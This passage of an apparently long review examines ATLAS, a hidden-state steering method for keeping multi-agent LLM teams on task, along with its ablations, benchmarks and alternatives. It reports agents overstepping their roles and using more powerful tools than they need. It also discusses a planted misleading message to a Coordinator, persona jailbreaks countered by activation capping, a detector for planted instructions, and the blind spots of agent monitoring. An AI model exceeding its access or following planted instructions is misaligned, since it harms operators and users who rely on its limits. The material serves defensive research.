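| LIBERO: robot tasks completed without a disturbance | 82.1–87.9% (A-MEM) | 86.7–92.1% |
| LIBERO: robot tasks completed despite a disturbance | 33.4–39.6% (A-MEM) | 44.1–51.7% |

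In the ToolACE test, the agents had to make two to six software calls in a row, often using the result of one call in the next. A single error spoils the whole chain, so a small improvement in each call produces a larger one over the whole chain. In a chain of four calls with independent errors, raising the success rate per call from about 86% to 88% would be enough to produce the reported gain.

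ALARA comes from *Herding CATs* (Agostino and D'Souza, 2026), which takes a principle from radiation safety, that exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable, and applies it to agents. Each agent gets only the tools and information its role requires. The benchmark has 115 practical tasks, such as handling files, searching the web and delegating work, and software checks the resulting files.

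The permissions result is relevant to role drift, but the remaining violation rate is high for long jobs. If violations were independent, a ten-turn task would have a 51% chance of at least one violation with ATLAS and a 62% chance with ALARA-Scoped, the version of the team that restricts each agent's access.

ALARA-Scoped's own violation rate is surprising because, in Agostino and D'Souza's design, the model receives only the tools on an agent's list, so the agent can't call any others. The violations may involve information instead of tools, or the adapted version may enforce its limits less strictly than the original. Strict enforcement would prevent forbidden tool calls even if an agent had drifted.

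The 4.9-point difference in completed tasks amounts to five or six tasks out of 115, which is small for this benchmark. When Agostino and D'Souza tested individual models, the smaller Qwen3-4B solved nine more tasks than Qwen3-8B (84 versus 75).

Agostino and D'Souza also tested Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of about the same size as Qwen3-8B. It solved 90 tasks, or 78%, compared with 72.3% for the Qwen3-8B agents with ATLAS. The comparison is rough because Agostino and D'Souza allowed up to five retries after an error. Under their rules, Qwen3-8B alone reached 65%, whereas the single agent in the ATLAS paper reached 54.2%. Still, upgrading the model might help more than adding ATLAS to an old one, and nobody has tested whether ATLAS would improve the newer model too.

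LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects according to written instructions. The researchers put ten agents in charge of the arm, with separate models for language, vision and movement, and tested three combinations of models. In some runs, they introduced one disturbance partway through:

| Disturbance, in the combination that uses Qwen3-8B | A-MEM | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
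| A misleading message tells the Coordinator to act directly or ignore the Planner | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| An object moves after the team has made its plan | 24.1% | 39.7% |
| A new instruction replaces the old one | 46.5% | 56.5% |

The largest gain, 15.6 points, came when an object moved and the plan became outdated. This fits the idea that ATLAS helps agents switch to newer facts. Across the three combinations, the gain over A-MEM was 10.7 to 12.1 points with a disturbance and 4.2 to 4.6 without one.

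Even with ATLAS, a single disturbance reduced the team's success rate from 92.1% to 51.7% in the Qwen3-8B combination. The team's results without a disturbance are also ordinary for this benchmark. Pramanik and colleagues note that standard robot-control models complete 90% to 98% of undisturbed tasks, so a team of agents may not be a natural way to control the arm.

### Would the gains carry over to long jobs?

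Most of the evidence comes from question-answering tests, which are easier to score than long jobs but may not predict how well agents finish them. The MemoryArena paper reports that agents with almost perfect scores on an older memory benchmark often failed MemoryArena's tasks, where later steps depend on earlier ones. In one kind of task, an agent plans a group trip as new travellers join, whose requests refer to other people's bookings. The 701 tasks take an average of 57 actions each.

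MemoryArena would therefore be a good test of ATLAS, but Pramanik and colleagues used it only as the basis for a competing system. Qwen3-8B might be too weak to show a difference. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), a Qwen3-8B agent attempted 270 of the travel-planning tasks with several kinds of memory. It scored between 2.6% and 4.0% with each, even with credit for plans that met only some of the travellers' wishes. A stronger open-weight model would be needed to test whether ATLAS helps agents finish such work.

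## How much of the improvement comes from steering the hidden states?

Steering accounts for less than half of ATLAS's lead over its strongest competitor, MemoryArena-Agent, on EverMemBench, a benchmark of questions about group chats. ATLAS scored 54.1 with a team of twelve Qwen3-8B agents, and MemoryArena-Agent scored 49.3. When Pramanik and colleagues switched off only the steering, ATLAS scored 52.1. Steering therefore adds 2.0 points of the 4.8-point lead, and the rest of the system adds the other 2.8.

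The benefit of steering is similar across the three groups of questions, at 2.6 points on recall, 1.7 on awareness and 1.9 on profiles. Each version was run three times, and scores varied by about 0.7 points between runs. Treating the runs as independent, our own estimate of the 95% confidence interval for the benefit is about 0.4 to 3.6 points. Steering probably helps, but its effect could be much smaller or larger than 2.0 points.

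The researchers made this comparison on only one benchmark and with only one model. They published no results without steering for AMemGym, the tests of tools, permissions and robots, or the larger Qwen2.5-72B. They also didn't report how well agents keep to their roles without steering. Other parts of the system could therefore account for much of the 93.5% role consistency, which is the result closest to the announcement's main claim.

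### What does the rest of the system contribute?

Removing the Monitor, the agent that checks every turn for drift, lowered the score by 4.5 points, more than twice the drop from removing steering. A team with steering but no Monitor scored 49.6, about the same as MemoryArena-Agent with a Monitor. Pramanik and colleagues didn't test a team with neither, so it is unclear whether steering would matter more without a Monitor to catch mistakes.

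The other 2.8 points of the lead are hard to explain. According to the paper, removing steering leaves "only the memory and role-prompting mechanisms", but competing teams had similar mechanisms. RAG-Mem, which has searchable notes and regular summaries, scored 46.6. Adding role declarations to the prompt-only team raised its score by 2.7 points. If RAG-Mem gained the same amount, it would score 49.3, still 2.8 points below ATLAS without steering. The paper doesn't explain what ATLAS's written memory does better.

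Elsewhere, the researchers say the version without steering keeps "role stabilization", "state refresh" and "task-switch correction", which in their experiments mean the role anchor, the updates to the state anchor and the updates to the task anchor. But in the published algorithm, the anchors influence the agents' text only through steering, so these three components should have no effect once steering is off.

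### Steering badly is worse than not steering

Pramanik and colleagues compare each altered version with the complete system. Performance falls by 5.2 points when the state anchor is frozen and by 5.0 when the role anchor is removed, and the researchers call these the two most critical components. But if both anchors work only through steering, neither can contribute more than steering as a whole, which adds 2.0 points.

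A more useful baseline is the same system without steering. The last column of this table is our own comparison:

| Version of steering | Score | Compared with no steering |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 54.1 | +2.0 |
| None | 52.1 | – |
| No task anchor | 51.6 | −0.5 |
| All anchors, at a third of the usual strength | 51.4 | −0.7 |
| Task anchor not updated when the objective changes | 51.2 | −0.9 |
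| No state anchor | 50.4 | −1.7 |
| Anchors made orthogonal | 50.3 | −1.8 |
| No role anchor | 49.1 | −3.0 |
| State anchor frozen at the start | 48.9 | −3.2 |
| State anchor only | 48.3 | −3.8 |
| Random directions instead of anchors | 47.8 | −4.3 |
| Role anchor only | 47.6 | −4.5 |
| Task anchor only | 46.8 | −5.3 |

Only the complete version performs better than no steering. Pramanik and colleagues note this for the combinations of anchors and conclude that all three anchors have to work together. The large losses therefore include harm from incomplete steering as well as the lost benefit of complete steering. The system loses 5.0 points without its role anchor, of which 2.0 are lost benefit and 3.0 are harm.

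Compared with no steering, a frozen state anchor lowered the score by 5.8 points on awareness questions, which include questions about rules that have since changed, and by 1.9 points on each of the other two groups. It was also worse than having no state anchor. This fits the idea that anchors carry information, since steering towards outdated facts seems to make agents more likely to use them.

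Other research has also found that steering can backfire. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which the same steering worked well on some inputs but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. An operator considering ATLAS should therefore compare it with the same team with steering turned off, not only with a team that has no memory system.

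### Why do such small changes do so much harm?

Some of these losses look too large for the changes that caused them. When the researchers left out an anchor, they didn't increase the weights of the others, so steering with the task anchor alone amplifies the task directions by only 5% and can turn a hidden state by at most 1.4 degrees. Yet that version scored 5.3 points lower than the version without steering.

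The version at a third of the usual strength makes this harder to explain. Like the task anchor alone, it amplifies the directions common to all three anchors by 5%, but it amplifies directions that belong only to the task by about 1.7%. It scored 51.4, compared with 46.8 for the task anchor alone. The 4.6-point difference would have to come from the task anchor alone amplifying some task directions by an extra 3.3%, and the directions specific to the role and the facts by slightly less.

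Steering with random directions scored 4.3 points lower than no steering, which is even stranger because the two should be almost identical. Sixty random directions should contain about 1.5% of a hidden state's squared length (60/4,096), which corresponds to 12% of its length. If each direction belongs to one random anchor, steering amplifies that part by 5%, so the added vector is only about 0.6% as long as the hidden state.

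In a separate experiment, Pramanik and colleagues completely removed the same number of random directions from the hidden states. This changed the hidden states about 20 times as much as random steering did, but lowered the complete system's score by only 0.8 points.

One possible explanation is that the random anchors did not stay random. If the software kept updating the state anchor, it would have added directions from the agents' messages after almost every turn. This version would then have come to resemble the one with only a state anchor, which scored 48.3. The researchers may also have enlarged the random push to match the size of ATLAS's normal push, though they mention matching only the number of directions, the layer and the steering strength.

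A larger random push could plausibly do harm. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compared steering that switched models between Chinese and English with random pushes of the same length. The random pushes usually had a much weaker effect, but they made some larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English. A random control can therefore show that the direction of a push matters, but it is a poor substitute for a control with no push.

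### Is steering sensitive to its settings?

The steering strength α had the largest effect among the settings that Pramanik and colleagues varied:

| Steering strength | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 52.1 |
| 0.05 | 51.4 |
| 0.10 | 53.2 |
| 0.15 (default) | 54.1 |
| 0.20 | 53.6 |

If the benefit grew in proportion to the steering strength, a strength of 0.05 would give a score of about 52.8. The actual score is 51.4, but the difference between 51.4 and 52.1 is small enough to be chance.

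Changing the other settings one at a time gave scores between 52.7 and 54.3, all above the version without steering, so steering helps even without the exact default values. The lowest of these scores came from making old state directions fade by 10% per turn instead of 5%, which removed most of the benefit. The highest, only 0.2 points above the default, came from making them fade by 2% per turn, so that a direction takes about 34 turns to lose half its importance. This suggests that the state anchor's benefit does not come from forgetting quickly.

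### Could a prompt do the same job?

Pramanik and colleagues tested two ways of using the anchor texts without changing hidden states. One version inserted the texts into every agent's prompt as reminders, and scored 48.9. The other used them to rank the memories and summaries that agents retrieved, and scored 49.8. According to the abstract, supplying the anchors by prompt or retrieval "recovers 4.3 points less" than steering.

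However, both versions scored lower than ATLAS without steering, which doesn't change hidden states either. At 52.1, ATLAS without steering is the best text-only version in the paper, and it trails the complete system by 2.0 points rather than 4.3.

The paper doesn't explain why reminders would make the system worse. The researchers say they kept the team and its memory the same, so the version with reminders should be the unsteered system plus some extra text. Adding that text apparently lowered the score by 3.2 points overall and by 3.9 on awareness questions. Lack of space is an unlikely reason, because we calculate that an average episode had room for about 1,500 extra tokens per model call before the software had to compress the history early. The reminders may have been badly worded or distracting, or the two versions may have differed in some other way.

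Reminders worked better in the negotiations and customer conversations described earlier. To show that steering achieves something prompts cannot, the researchers would need to try several kinds of reminder in the unsteered system and compare the best one with steering. They could also test whether steering and reminders work better together.

### Would another steering method work as well?

The main results don't show how much of the improvement comes from steering, because ActAdd and SEA, the competing systems that use older steering methods, steered only three agents and lacked ATLAS's memory.

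ActAdd gained 4.1 points and SEA gained 5.0 over the team that had only prompts, both more than ATLAS gained from steering every agent. These larger gains don't show that the older methods are better, because a weak team is easier to improve than a strong one. But the experiments can't rule out that SEA, too, would have added about two points to ATLAS's unsteered system. A fair comparison would put each method into the same system and steer the same agents.

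The researchers checked whether ATLAS benefited more than SEA and ActAdd from a careful choice of layer. They replaced each model's best layer with its middle layer in the team that runs on six different models. ATLAS fell from 49.2 to 47.9, SEA from 42.0 to 41.3 and ActAdd from 41.0 to 40.4. ATLAS lost slightly more than the others but stayed well ahead, so the choice of layer explains little of its lead.

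### Does the model use the anchor directions?

Pramanik and colleagues also removed all the anchor directions from the hidden states at the steering layer. The score fell by 7.2 points, from 54.1 to 46.9. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 0.8 points. They conclude that the anchor directions are "functionally implicated, not incidental".

The result supports that conclusion, but the two experiments removed very different amounts of the hidden state, even though they removed the same number of directions. On a coherent turn, the similarity with the task anchor alone averages 0.82, so the anchors together contain at least 67% of the hidden state's squared length (0.82²). That is roughly 45 times as much as the random directions, which contain about 1.5%. Removing that much would probably hurt performance whether or not the directions had anything to do with the task.

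Part of the loss may also come from disabling steering. If the researchers removed the anchor directions before steering, steering had nothing left to amplify, and the loss relative to an unsteered team is 5.2 points. A better control would remove directions that account for as much of the hidden state but come from unrelated text.

The team did surprisingly well. It slightly outscored the intact RAG-Mem team, even though the experiment may have removed two thirds of the squared length from every token's hidden state. The paper does not say whether the removal applied to every token.

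### Do the anchors capture meaning?

The published method doesn't subtract the average hidden state, so the anchors might partly represent something common to all text instead of the task, the role and the facts.

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* gives an example from the older model GPT-2 XL. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up which words each average pointed to most strongly. All three pointed to the same general words, such as "enormous" and "massive". After the researchers subtracted the average of other text, the fantasy direction pointed to "enchanted", the science fiction one to "interstellar" and the sports one to "victorious". In an experiment with GPT-J, subtracting the average raised the accuracy of steering on six simple tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer, but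 it did not help at every layer.

The effect is extreme in the model family that the ATLAS team used most. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared hidden states from text in ten languages. At layer 14 of the base version of Qwen3-8B, randomly chosen pairs of hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. The similarity stayed high throughout the middle layers, and the paper shows the same narrow cone of hidden states at layer 18, where ATLAS steers.

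They also found that the largest directions can miss important information. After they subtracted the average, two directions accounted for 98% of the remaining variation. A classifier given only those two directions identified a text's language no better than chance, while one given everything else was right 96% to 99% of the time. ATLAS keeps the largest directions, up to 90% of the total, so it could miss information about roles and facts in the same way.

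But the figures from the ATLAS pilot study don't fit this explanation. If hidden states in Qwen3-8B are that similar, an anchor containing their common direction would have a similarity close to 1 with almost any text, on task or off it, but the pilot's averages were 0.81 and 0.43. A single direction would also meet the 90% rule, whereas the researchers report at least five. They may have removed the common direction in a step that the paper leaves out, or measured similarity differently from how they describe it, and the code would show which.

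Common directions also vary between models, which matters for the team that mixes six models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged hidden states for each token type in Gemma 2. In the deeper layers, these averages were closer to their common centre than that centre was to zero, so they pointed in broadly similar directions. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) found that in one layer of Llama 3.2, similarities between about 0.5 and 0.9 fell to nearly zero when the average was removed. But *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average similarity of only about 0.2 between the final hidden states of different prompts in a Llama and a Mistral model, compared with about 0.8 in Pythia.

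Subtracting the average does not always help, either. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model's internal representations of demographic groups with survey data. Removing the shared direction raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30 but slightly lowered the correlation within each of the three kinds of group tested.

### What happens when the anchor texts change?

The best evidence that the anchors capture meaning comes from tests in which Pramanik and colleagues changed the texts. The last column is again our own:

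| Anchor texts | Score | Compared with no steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.1 | +2.0 |
| Paraphrased | 53.8 | +1.7 |
| Cut to 75% of their length | 53.6 | +1.5 |
| Cut to 50% | 52.4 | +0.3 |
| With 30% lexical noise | 50.1 | −2.0 |
| Cut to 25% | 49.2 | −2.9 |
| With contradictions added | 46.5 | −5.6 |
| With roles swapped | 44.4 | −7.7 |

Three sets of paraphrases worked almost as well as the original texts, so steering does not depend on exact wording. Swapping the roles did the most damage. If the anchors contained only what all texts have in common, replacing one agent's job description with another's would make no difference. So the meaning of the role texts must matter, provided that the researchers swapped only the anchors and not the agents' written instructions. They say they kept all other settings fixed, but they don't mention the instructions specifically.

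The size of the loss is again puzzling. Swapping the role anchor leaves the task and state anchors intact and amplifies directions specific to the wrong role by 5%. Yet the system scored 2.5 points lower with the swap than with every anchor direction removed from the hidden states.

These tests can't show whether a common direction contributes part of the 2.0-point benefit. Changing such a direction can affect a model's performance even if the change contains no information about the task. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state is unusually large and points the same way in every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced its influence, which raised a fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 53.8% to 54.3%. That intervention weakened a common direction, whereas ATLAS would strengthen one.

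The paper lacks a control that steers with anchors from unrelated text, such as recipes of the same length as the job descriptions. These anchors would contain whatever is common to all text but nothing about the task. Random directions can't replace this control because they contain very little of the direction common to all text.

The table also shows how much steering depends on good job descriptions. Cutting the descriptions in half removed nearly all of the benefit, and contradictory descriptions lowered the score by more than steering normally raises it. Pramanik and colleagues note that the worst results are close to the scores of RAG-Mem and the team with role declarations, and treat them as a rough lower limit. But an operator with unreliable descriptions could score 52.1 by switching steering off.

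### What explains the rise in alignment?

ATLAS raised the average alignment with the anchors by 0.31 compared with the team that had only prompts. ActAdd and SEA each raised it by 0.06, RAG-Mem by 0.03 and role declarations by 0.02. Pramanik and colleagues cite this difference as a reason to combine the three anchors in one kernel.

As calculated earlier, a single steering step raises the alignment of an average drifted turn only from 0.43 to about 0.48. To reach 0.74 in one step, steering would have to multiply the anchor component by about 2.3 instead of 1.15.

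The rest could come from what the agents write. If small early corrections keep an agent on task, its later messages will be more relevant, and so will the text that it and the other agents read next. Alignment would then rise because the agents drift less. In the pilot study, alignment differed by 0.38 between coherent and drifted turns. If half of all turns drift without ATLAS, as the human audit suggests, preventing all of that drift would raise average alignment by 0.19. Steering itself adds about 0.04 on coherent turns, for a total of 0.23. A rise of 0.31 would require about 72% of turns to drift without ATLAS and none with it. The rise is easier to explain if the researchers measured it only on turns that would otherwise have drifted, but they don't specify which turns they used.

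Another possible explanation is that the state anchor absorbs directions from the agents' own messages. If it came to match the agent's hidden states perfectly, state alignment on a drifted turn would rise from 0.44 to 1. State alignment is one of three scores in the average, so this alone could raise the average by up to 0.19. But it can't explain all of the improvement, because alignment with the task and the role also stayed higher with ATLAS when the researchers followed longer conversations turn by turn, and those anchors are normally fixed.

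One objection is that ATLAS steers towards the same anchors that the alignment score uses. Pramanik and colleagues respond that random directions scored low and that removing the anchor directions made results worse. Both findings concern answers on EverMemBench, so they can't show what raised the alignment. Higher alignment doesn't reliably bring better answers either. SEA gained 5.0 points over the team with only prompts while raising alignment by just 0.06.

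The comparison behind the 0.31 also includes everything else ATLAS adds to that team, such as its written memory. To isolate the effect of steering, the researchers would have to measure the unsteered version of ATLAS in the same way, using the initial anchors for both versions and reading the hidden states before any steering.

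## What other ways are there to keep agents on task?

Most alternatives to ATLAS control what an agent reads, which tools it can use, or what happens to its messages. Because they work from outside the model, they also work with closed models. Other methods read or change hidden states, as ATLAS does, but some act only when something looks wrong.

### Reminders and managed memory

The simplest remedy is to repeat the agent's task or role in the text it reads. Reminders reduced drift in the negotiations and customer conversations described earlier. In Pramanik and colleagues' tests, role declarations in every message raised a prompt-only team's scores by 2.4 to 2.9 points. The gain was similar for all three teams on both main memory benchmarks. Reminders are easy to add, but an operator has to test the wording because a badly written reminder can distract the agent.

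An agent reminded of its role can still miss that the budget has changed. Managed memory addresses that problem by storing facts outside the conversation, updating them and retrieving them when an agent needs them. On AMemGym, the benchmark about a user's changing life, prompt-only agents in the Qwen3-8B team gave 40.9% of their answers without facts they should have stored or retrieved. A-MEM, the memory system with linked notes, reduced this to 30.8%, but on the group-chat benchmark it used 40% more tokens than the prompt-only team. Neither role reminders nor managed memory can stop an agent that knows its role and the facts but oversteps anyway.

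### Limits on tools and information

An operator can make some kinds of overstepping impossible. With the tool lists that Agostino and D'Souza use, for example, a Memory-Reader has no tool for changing the record, so it can't change it however far it has drifted. If it had only a written instruction not to change the record, it might still do so.

Shorter tool lists may also reduce honest mistakes. Agostino and D'Souza cite experiments in which tool-call accuracy fell from about 95% to about 25% as the catalogue grew from one to eight tools. Their own benchmark compares 22 models under the same design, but it doesn't compare the same team with and without limits, so it can't show how much the limits help.

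Agents do use excess access when they have it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. In the paper's example of excess access, an agent summarising the open issues in one code repository needs two read-only tools, but its access token may cover every tool in every repository.

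An agent limited to a list of approved tools can still misuse them, for example by emailing the wrong person or attaching too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends also limiting when an agent may call a tool, what it may enter (such as the recipient or the amount), how much data comes back, and what access it can pass on to other agents. Some recent systems narrow an agent's access at each step of the job. Deciding what a step requires is difficult because a request in ordinary language can be ambiguous, and a manipulated one can call for too much access.

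Limits that are too tight stop legitimate work. The same paper proposes measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that agent developers tie permissions to the current task instead of the agent's permanent identity, that organisations deploying agents require fresh approval for anything outside that task, and that cloud platforms provide isolated environments to run the agents in.

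These limits are the strongest protection against role drift that involves a forbidden action. They do much less to prevent task drift and state staleness, since an agent can pursue an abandoned plan or use last month's budget without exceeding its permissions.

### Checking messages and actions

Another option is to check each message before other agents see it. Pramanik and colleagues describe controllers that compare a finished message with a written statement of the agent's role and repair it if necessary. These controllers don't need access to hidden states, and Pramanik and colleagues present ATLAS as complementary to them. Such a controller would also stop other agents from building on a mistake, which is the main benefit the University of Florida attributes to early correction. But the agent would still have made the mistake, and the check takes extra time.

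Monitoring systems look for problems across whole sessions. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Agent Anomaly Detection, which Google was offering in a private preview in September 2026. It reads the logs of agents' steps to find agents that abandon their declared roles, misuse tools or get stuck in loops. A fast statistical check of all the traffic picks out unusual sessions, which a language model then examines in depth.

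In one example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No single call fails or breaks a rule, but the pattern is unusual. The same design could miss drift that looks ordinary. An agent that plans with an outdated budget may make the usual number and kinds of calls, in which case the language model would never examine its session.

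The system also works only with agents that run on Google's platform, use its Python development kit, and log the full text of prompts and replies. It reports each finding to the operator with a severity rating, an explanation and recommended actions, but it doesn't correct the agent.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026) comes closer to ATLAS's idea of an anchor, but it works with text alone. It compares each prompt with example texts of on-task and off-task work and labels it aligned, neutral or deviating. Users can mark alerts as right or wrong, and the software adjusts the examples accordingly. The developers set the thresholds with only 100 synthetic prompts, half of them off task, so each off-task prompt changes the measured detection rate by two percentage points. The tool checks only the prompts an agent receives, so it would not raise an alert if an agent went astray after an ordinary prompt.

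### Training a coordinator against drift

Agents in a team can each make a sensible decision and still work against one another, because each sees only part of the situation. Park, Kang and Kwon call this coordination drift in *Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective*. Their system, DriCo, has a coordinator that combines the agents' partial information into one shared description. Each agent then sets itself a sub-goal and chooses actions based on their estimated value.

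The researchers train the coordinator to prefer shared descriptions that lead to less drift. They tested it in a version of Overcooked, a game in which players prepare meals together, and held back some recipe combinations to see whether the training would carry over. They report less drift and more stable coordination, though their abstract doesn't say by how much. The approach could suit a team that repeatedly does the same kind of work. But it requires training, which ATLAS avoids, and a cooking game has clearer goals than most office projects.

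### From activation addition to ATLAS

Steering methods have come to use more information about what the model should do. Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues published in 2023, needs only two contrasting prompts. Inference-time intervention, from the same year, steers models towards truthful answers. In 2024, Qiu and colleagues introduced Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA), which uses sets of good and bad examples. It uses singular value decomposition to find the activation directions associated with each set, then strengthens those linked to good examples and weakens those linked to bad ones.

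ATLAS also uses a singular value decomposition, but only on texts that describe what the agent should be doing. This makes it easier to set up for a new job, because nobody has to collect examples of failure. It also means ATLAS has no direction to weaken. Its main additions are combining the task, role and facts in one kernel and updating the facts after every turn.

### Activation capping

Unlike ATLAS, activation capping acts only when a set condition is met. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to keep models in their default character, the helpful assistant that companies train them to be.

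The researchers had three open-weight models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the hidden states for each character, then subtracted the average across all characters from the average for the model's normal answers. They called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Unlike ATLAS's anchors, it leaves out whatever the two averages have in common.

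They then measured how far models moved along this axis in conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user. Models stayed in their normal range during coding and writing help, but drifted out of it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, which suggests that drift depends more on a conversation's content than on its length.

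Activation capping sets a minimum for the hidden state's component along the axis. If *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, *p* is the component of the hidden state *h* along it, and τ is the minimum, then

*h*′ = *h* + (τ − *p*) *v* if *p* is below τ, and *h*′ = *h* otherwise

The three-number example from earlier shows how this differs from ATLAS. Suppose that both methods use the single medical direction (1, 0, 0), that the minimum is 5, and that ATLAS amplifies the direction by its maximum of 15%:

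| Method | On-task state (6, 3, 2) | Drifted state (2, 3, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | (6, 3, 2), unchanged | (5, 3, 6) |
| ATLAS | (6.9, 3, 2) | (2.3, 3, 6) |

Capping doesn't change the on-task state and makes a large correction to the drifted one, while ATLAS adds three times as much to the on-task state as to the drifted one.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. To get a useful effect, they had to apply it at several neighbouring layers, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. The test used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three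 models in the study, so we estimate that more than a quarter would still work with capping.

Two details of the design make the result less clear-cut. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same tests, so the best setting would probably do slightly worse on new ones. They also set the minimum at about the level of an average Assistant reply. Many normal replies must fall below it, so capping probably changes a large share of them too.

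A later study, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), measured where Qwen3 32B's normal replies in different languages fall on the English axis and concluded that minimums set for English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal replies fall below the English minimum, capping would alter them even when nothing is wrong.

For teams of agents, the larger problem is that a Planner and a Memory-Writer both behave like assistants. The axis can show that a model has started to act like a ghost, but probably not that the Memory-Writer has started to do the Planner's job. It also contains no information about the current budget. Models stay stable on the axis during coding help, which suggests that capping would seldom be needed in routine work. ATLAS could still use the capping rule by setting a minimum for each anchor, so that it leaves healthy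 turns alone and pushes harder on drifted ones, but someone would have to choose that minimum for every model and role.

### Detecting planted instructions

The detector in *Get my drift?* looks for instructions that someone has planted in a web page or other outside document. The researchers count any influence of such an instruction as task drift, even if the instruction is harmless, because outside documents should supply information and not orders.

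A simple linear classifier trained on ordinary instructions, such as trivia questions hidden in encyclopedia paragraphs, also detected jailbreaks and malicious requests that were not in its training data. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on six models, and it outperformed two other detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Shields.

The detector responds to how the model interprets the text, not only to its wording. It flagged questions that the document addressed to the model as instructions, but was less likely to flag the same questions when they occurred naturally in the text. The signal also became much weaker when the user's prompt warned the model that the text contained instructions it should ignore. The researchers released their data and tools as TaskTracker, which includes more than 500,000 examples.

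These results are far stronger than those of the detector for failed customer-service runs described earlier, but the task is also easier, because a planted instruction, unlike gradual drift, arrives at a known moment.

A detector that flags every new instruction is also harder to use with a team of agents, because it would flag the Coordinator's legitimate orders. The operator would have to treat the Coordinator's messages as part of the task and apply the detector only to web pages, files and other outside material. The detector would then protect the team from hijacking but not from a Coordinator that has drifted from the task.

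### Predicting when output turns bad

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, developed a formula to predict when a chatbot will switch from good answers to bad ones. They published it in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a model for local AI, which runs on the user's own device.

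*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), a February preprint, derives such a formula from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of a text influences the next token. It uses six examples of good content, such as "The Earth is round", and six of bad content, such as "The Earth is flat". Averaging each set's hidden states near the end of the network gives a good vector *B* and a bad vector *D*. The vector *A* represents the user's prompt.

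The formula compares dot products, which come from the same multiply-and-add calculation as in the earlier medical example. If *A*·*D* is greater than *A*·*B*, the formula predicts bad content immediately. Otherwise the model starts with good content, and the number of good phrases before it turns bad is

*n* = (*A*·*B* − *A*·*D*) exp(*A*·*B*/*T*) / [(*B*·*D* − *B*·*B*) exp(*B*·*B*/*T*)]

rounded up to a whole number. The exponentials determine how much attention the prompt and the good phrases receive, and *T* is a constant that depends on the model's design.

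Suppose the prompt favours good content by 0.30, each good phrase favours bad content by 0.08, and all receive equal attention. After three good phrases, the balance is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, which still favours good content. After four, it is −0.02, and the output turns bad.

A good phrase can favour bad content because a dot product depends on length as well as direction. In an example from the preprint, *B* is (0.8, 0) and *D* is (0.9, 0.5), so *B*·*D* is 0.72 while *B*·*B* is only 0.64. When *B*·*B* is larger, good content can continue indefinitely.

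Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. It correctly predicted whether bad content would come immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases. Always predicting "immediately" would have been right in 13. The researchers also report 15 correct predictions out of 16 after excluding two cases too close to call.

The method handles negation poorly. "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" share most of their words and have similar vectors, even though they mean opposite things. This could matter for agents, because their job descriptions often include prohibitions. If ATLAS's role texts include them, its anchors might contain directions for the forbidden actions too.

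In a second preprint, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) extend the test to a larger model. They report 19 correct predictions out of 21 and compare this with the 50% expected from guessing. That is a low baseline, since always predicting "immediately" scored 72% in the first study. Six of the seven models were also in the first study, and the new one, Pythia-12B, contributes only three cases.

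They also analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from conversations with 19 people who had been harmed by talking to chatbots. The share of earlier content that was undesirable best predicted whether the next message would be undesirable too, with an odds ratio of 4.7. Conversation length had almost no effect (1.04, where 1 means none). This fits the studies in which agents inherited drift from the text they were given. It is weaker evidence for the formula itself, because they analysed the content of messages, not hidden states.

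To use the formula with agents, an operator would have to know in advance what bad output looks like. For a Memory-Writer, the operator could try examples of record-keeping as the good content and examples of answering users as the bad content. ATLAS needs only a description of the right behaviour, so it can in principle respond to mistakes that nobody expected. The formula's advantage is that it makes a prediction that a test can prove wrong.

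### Side effects of steering

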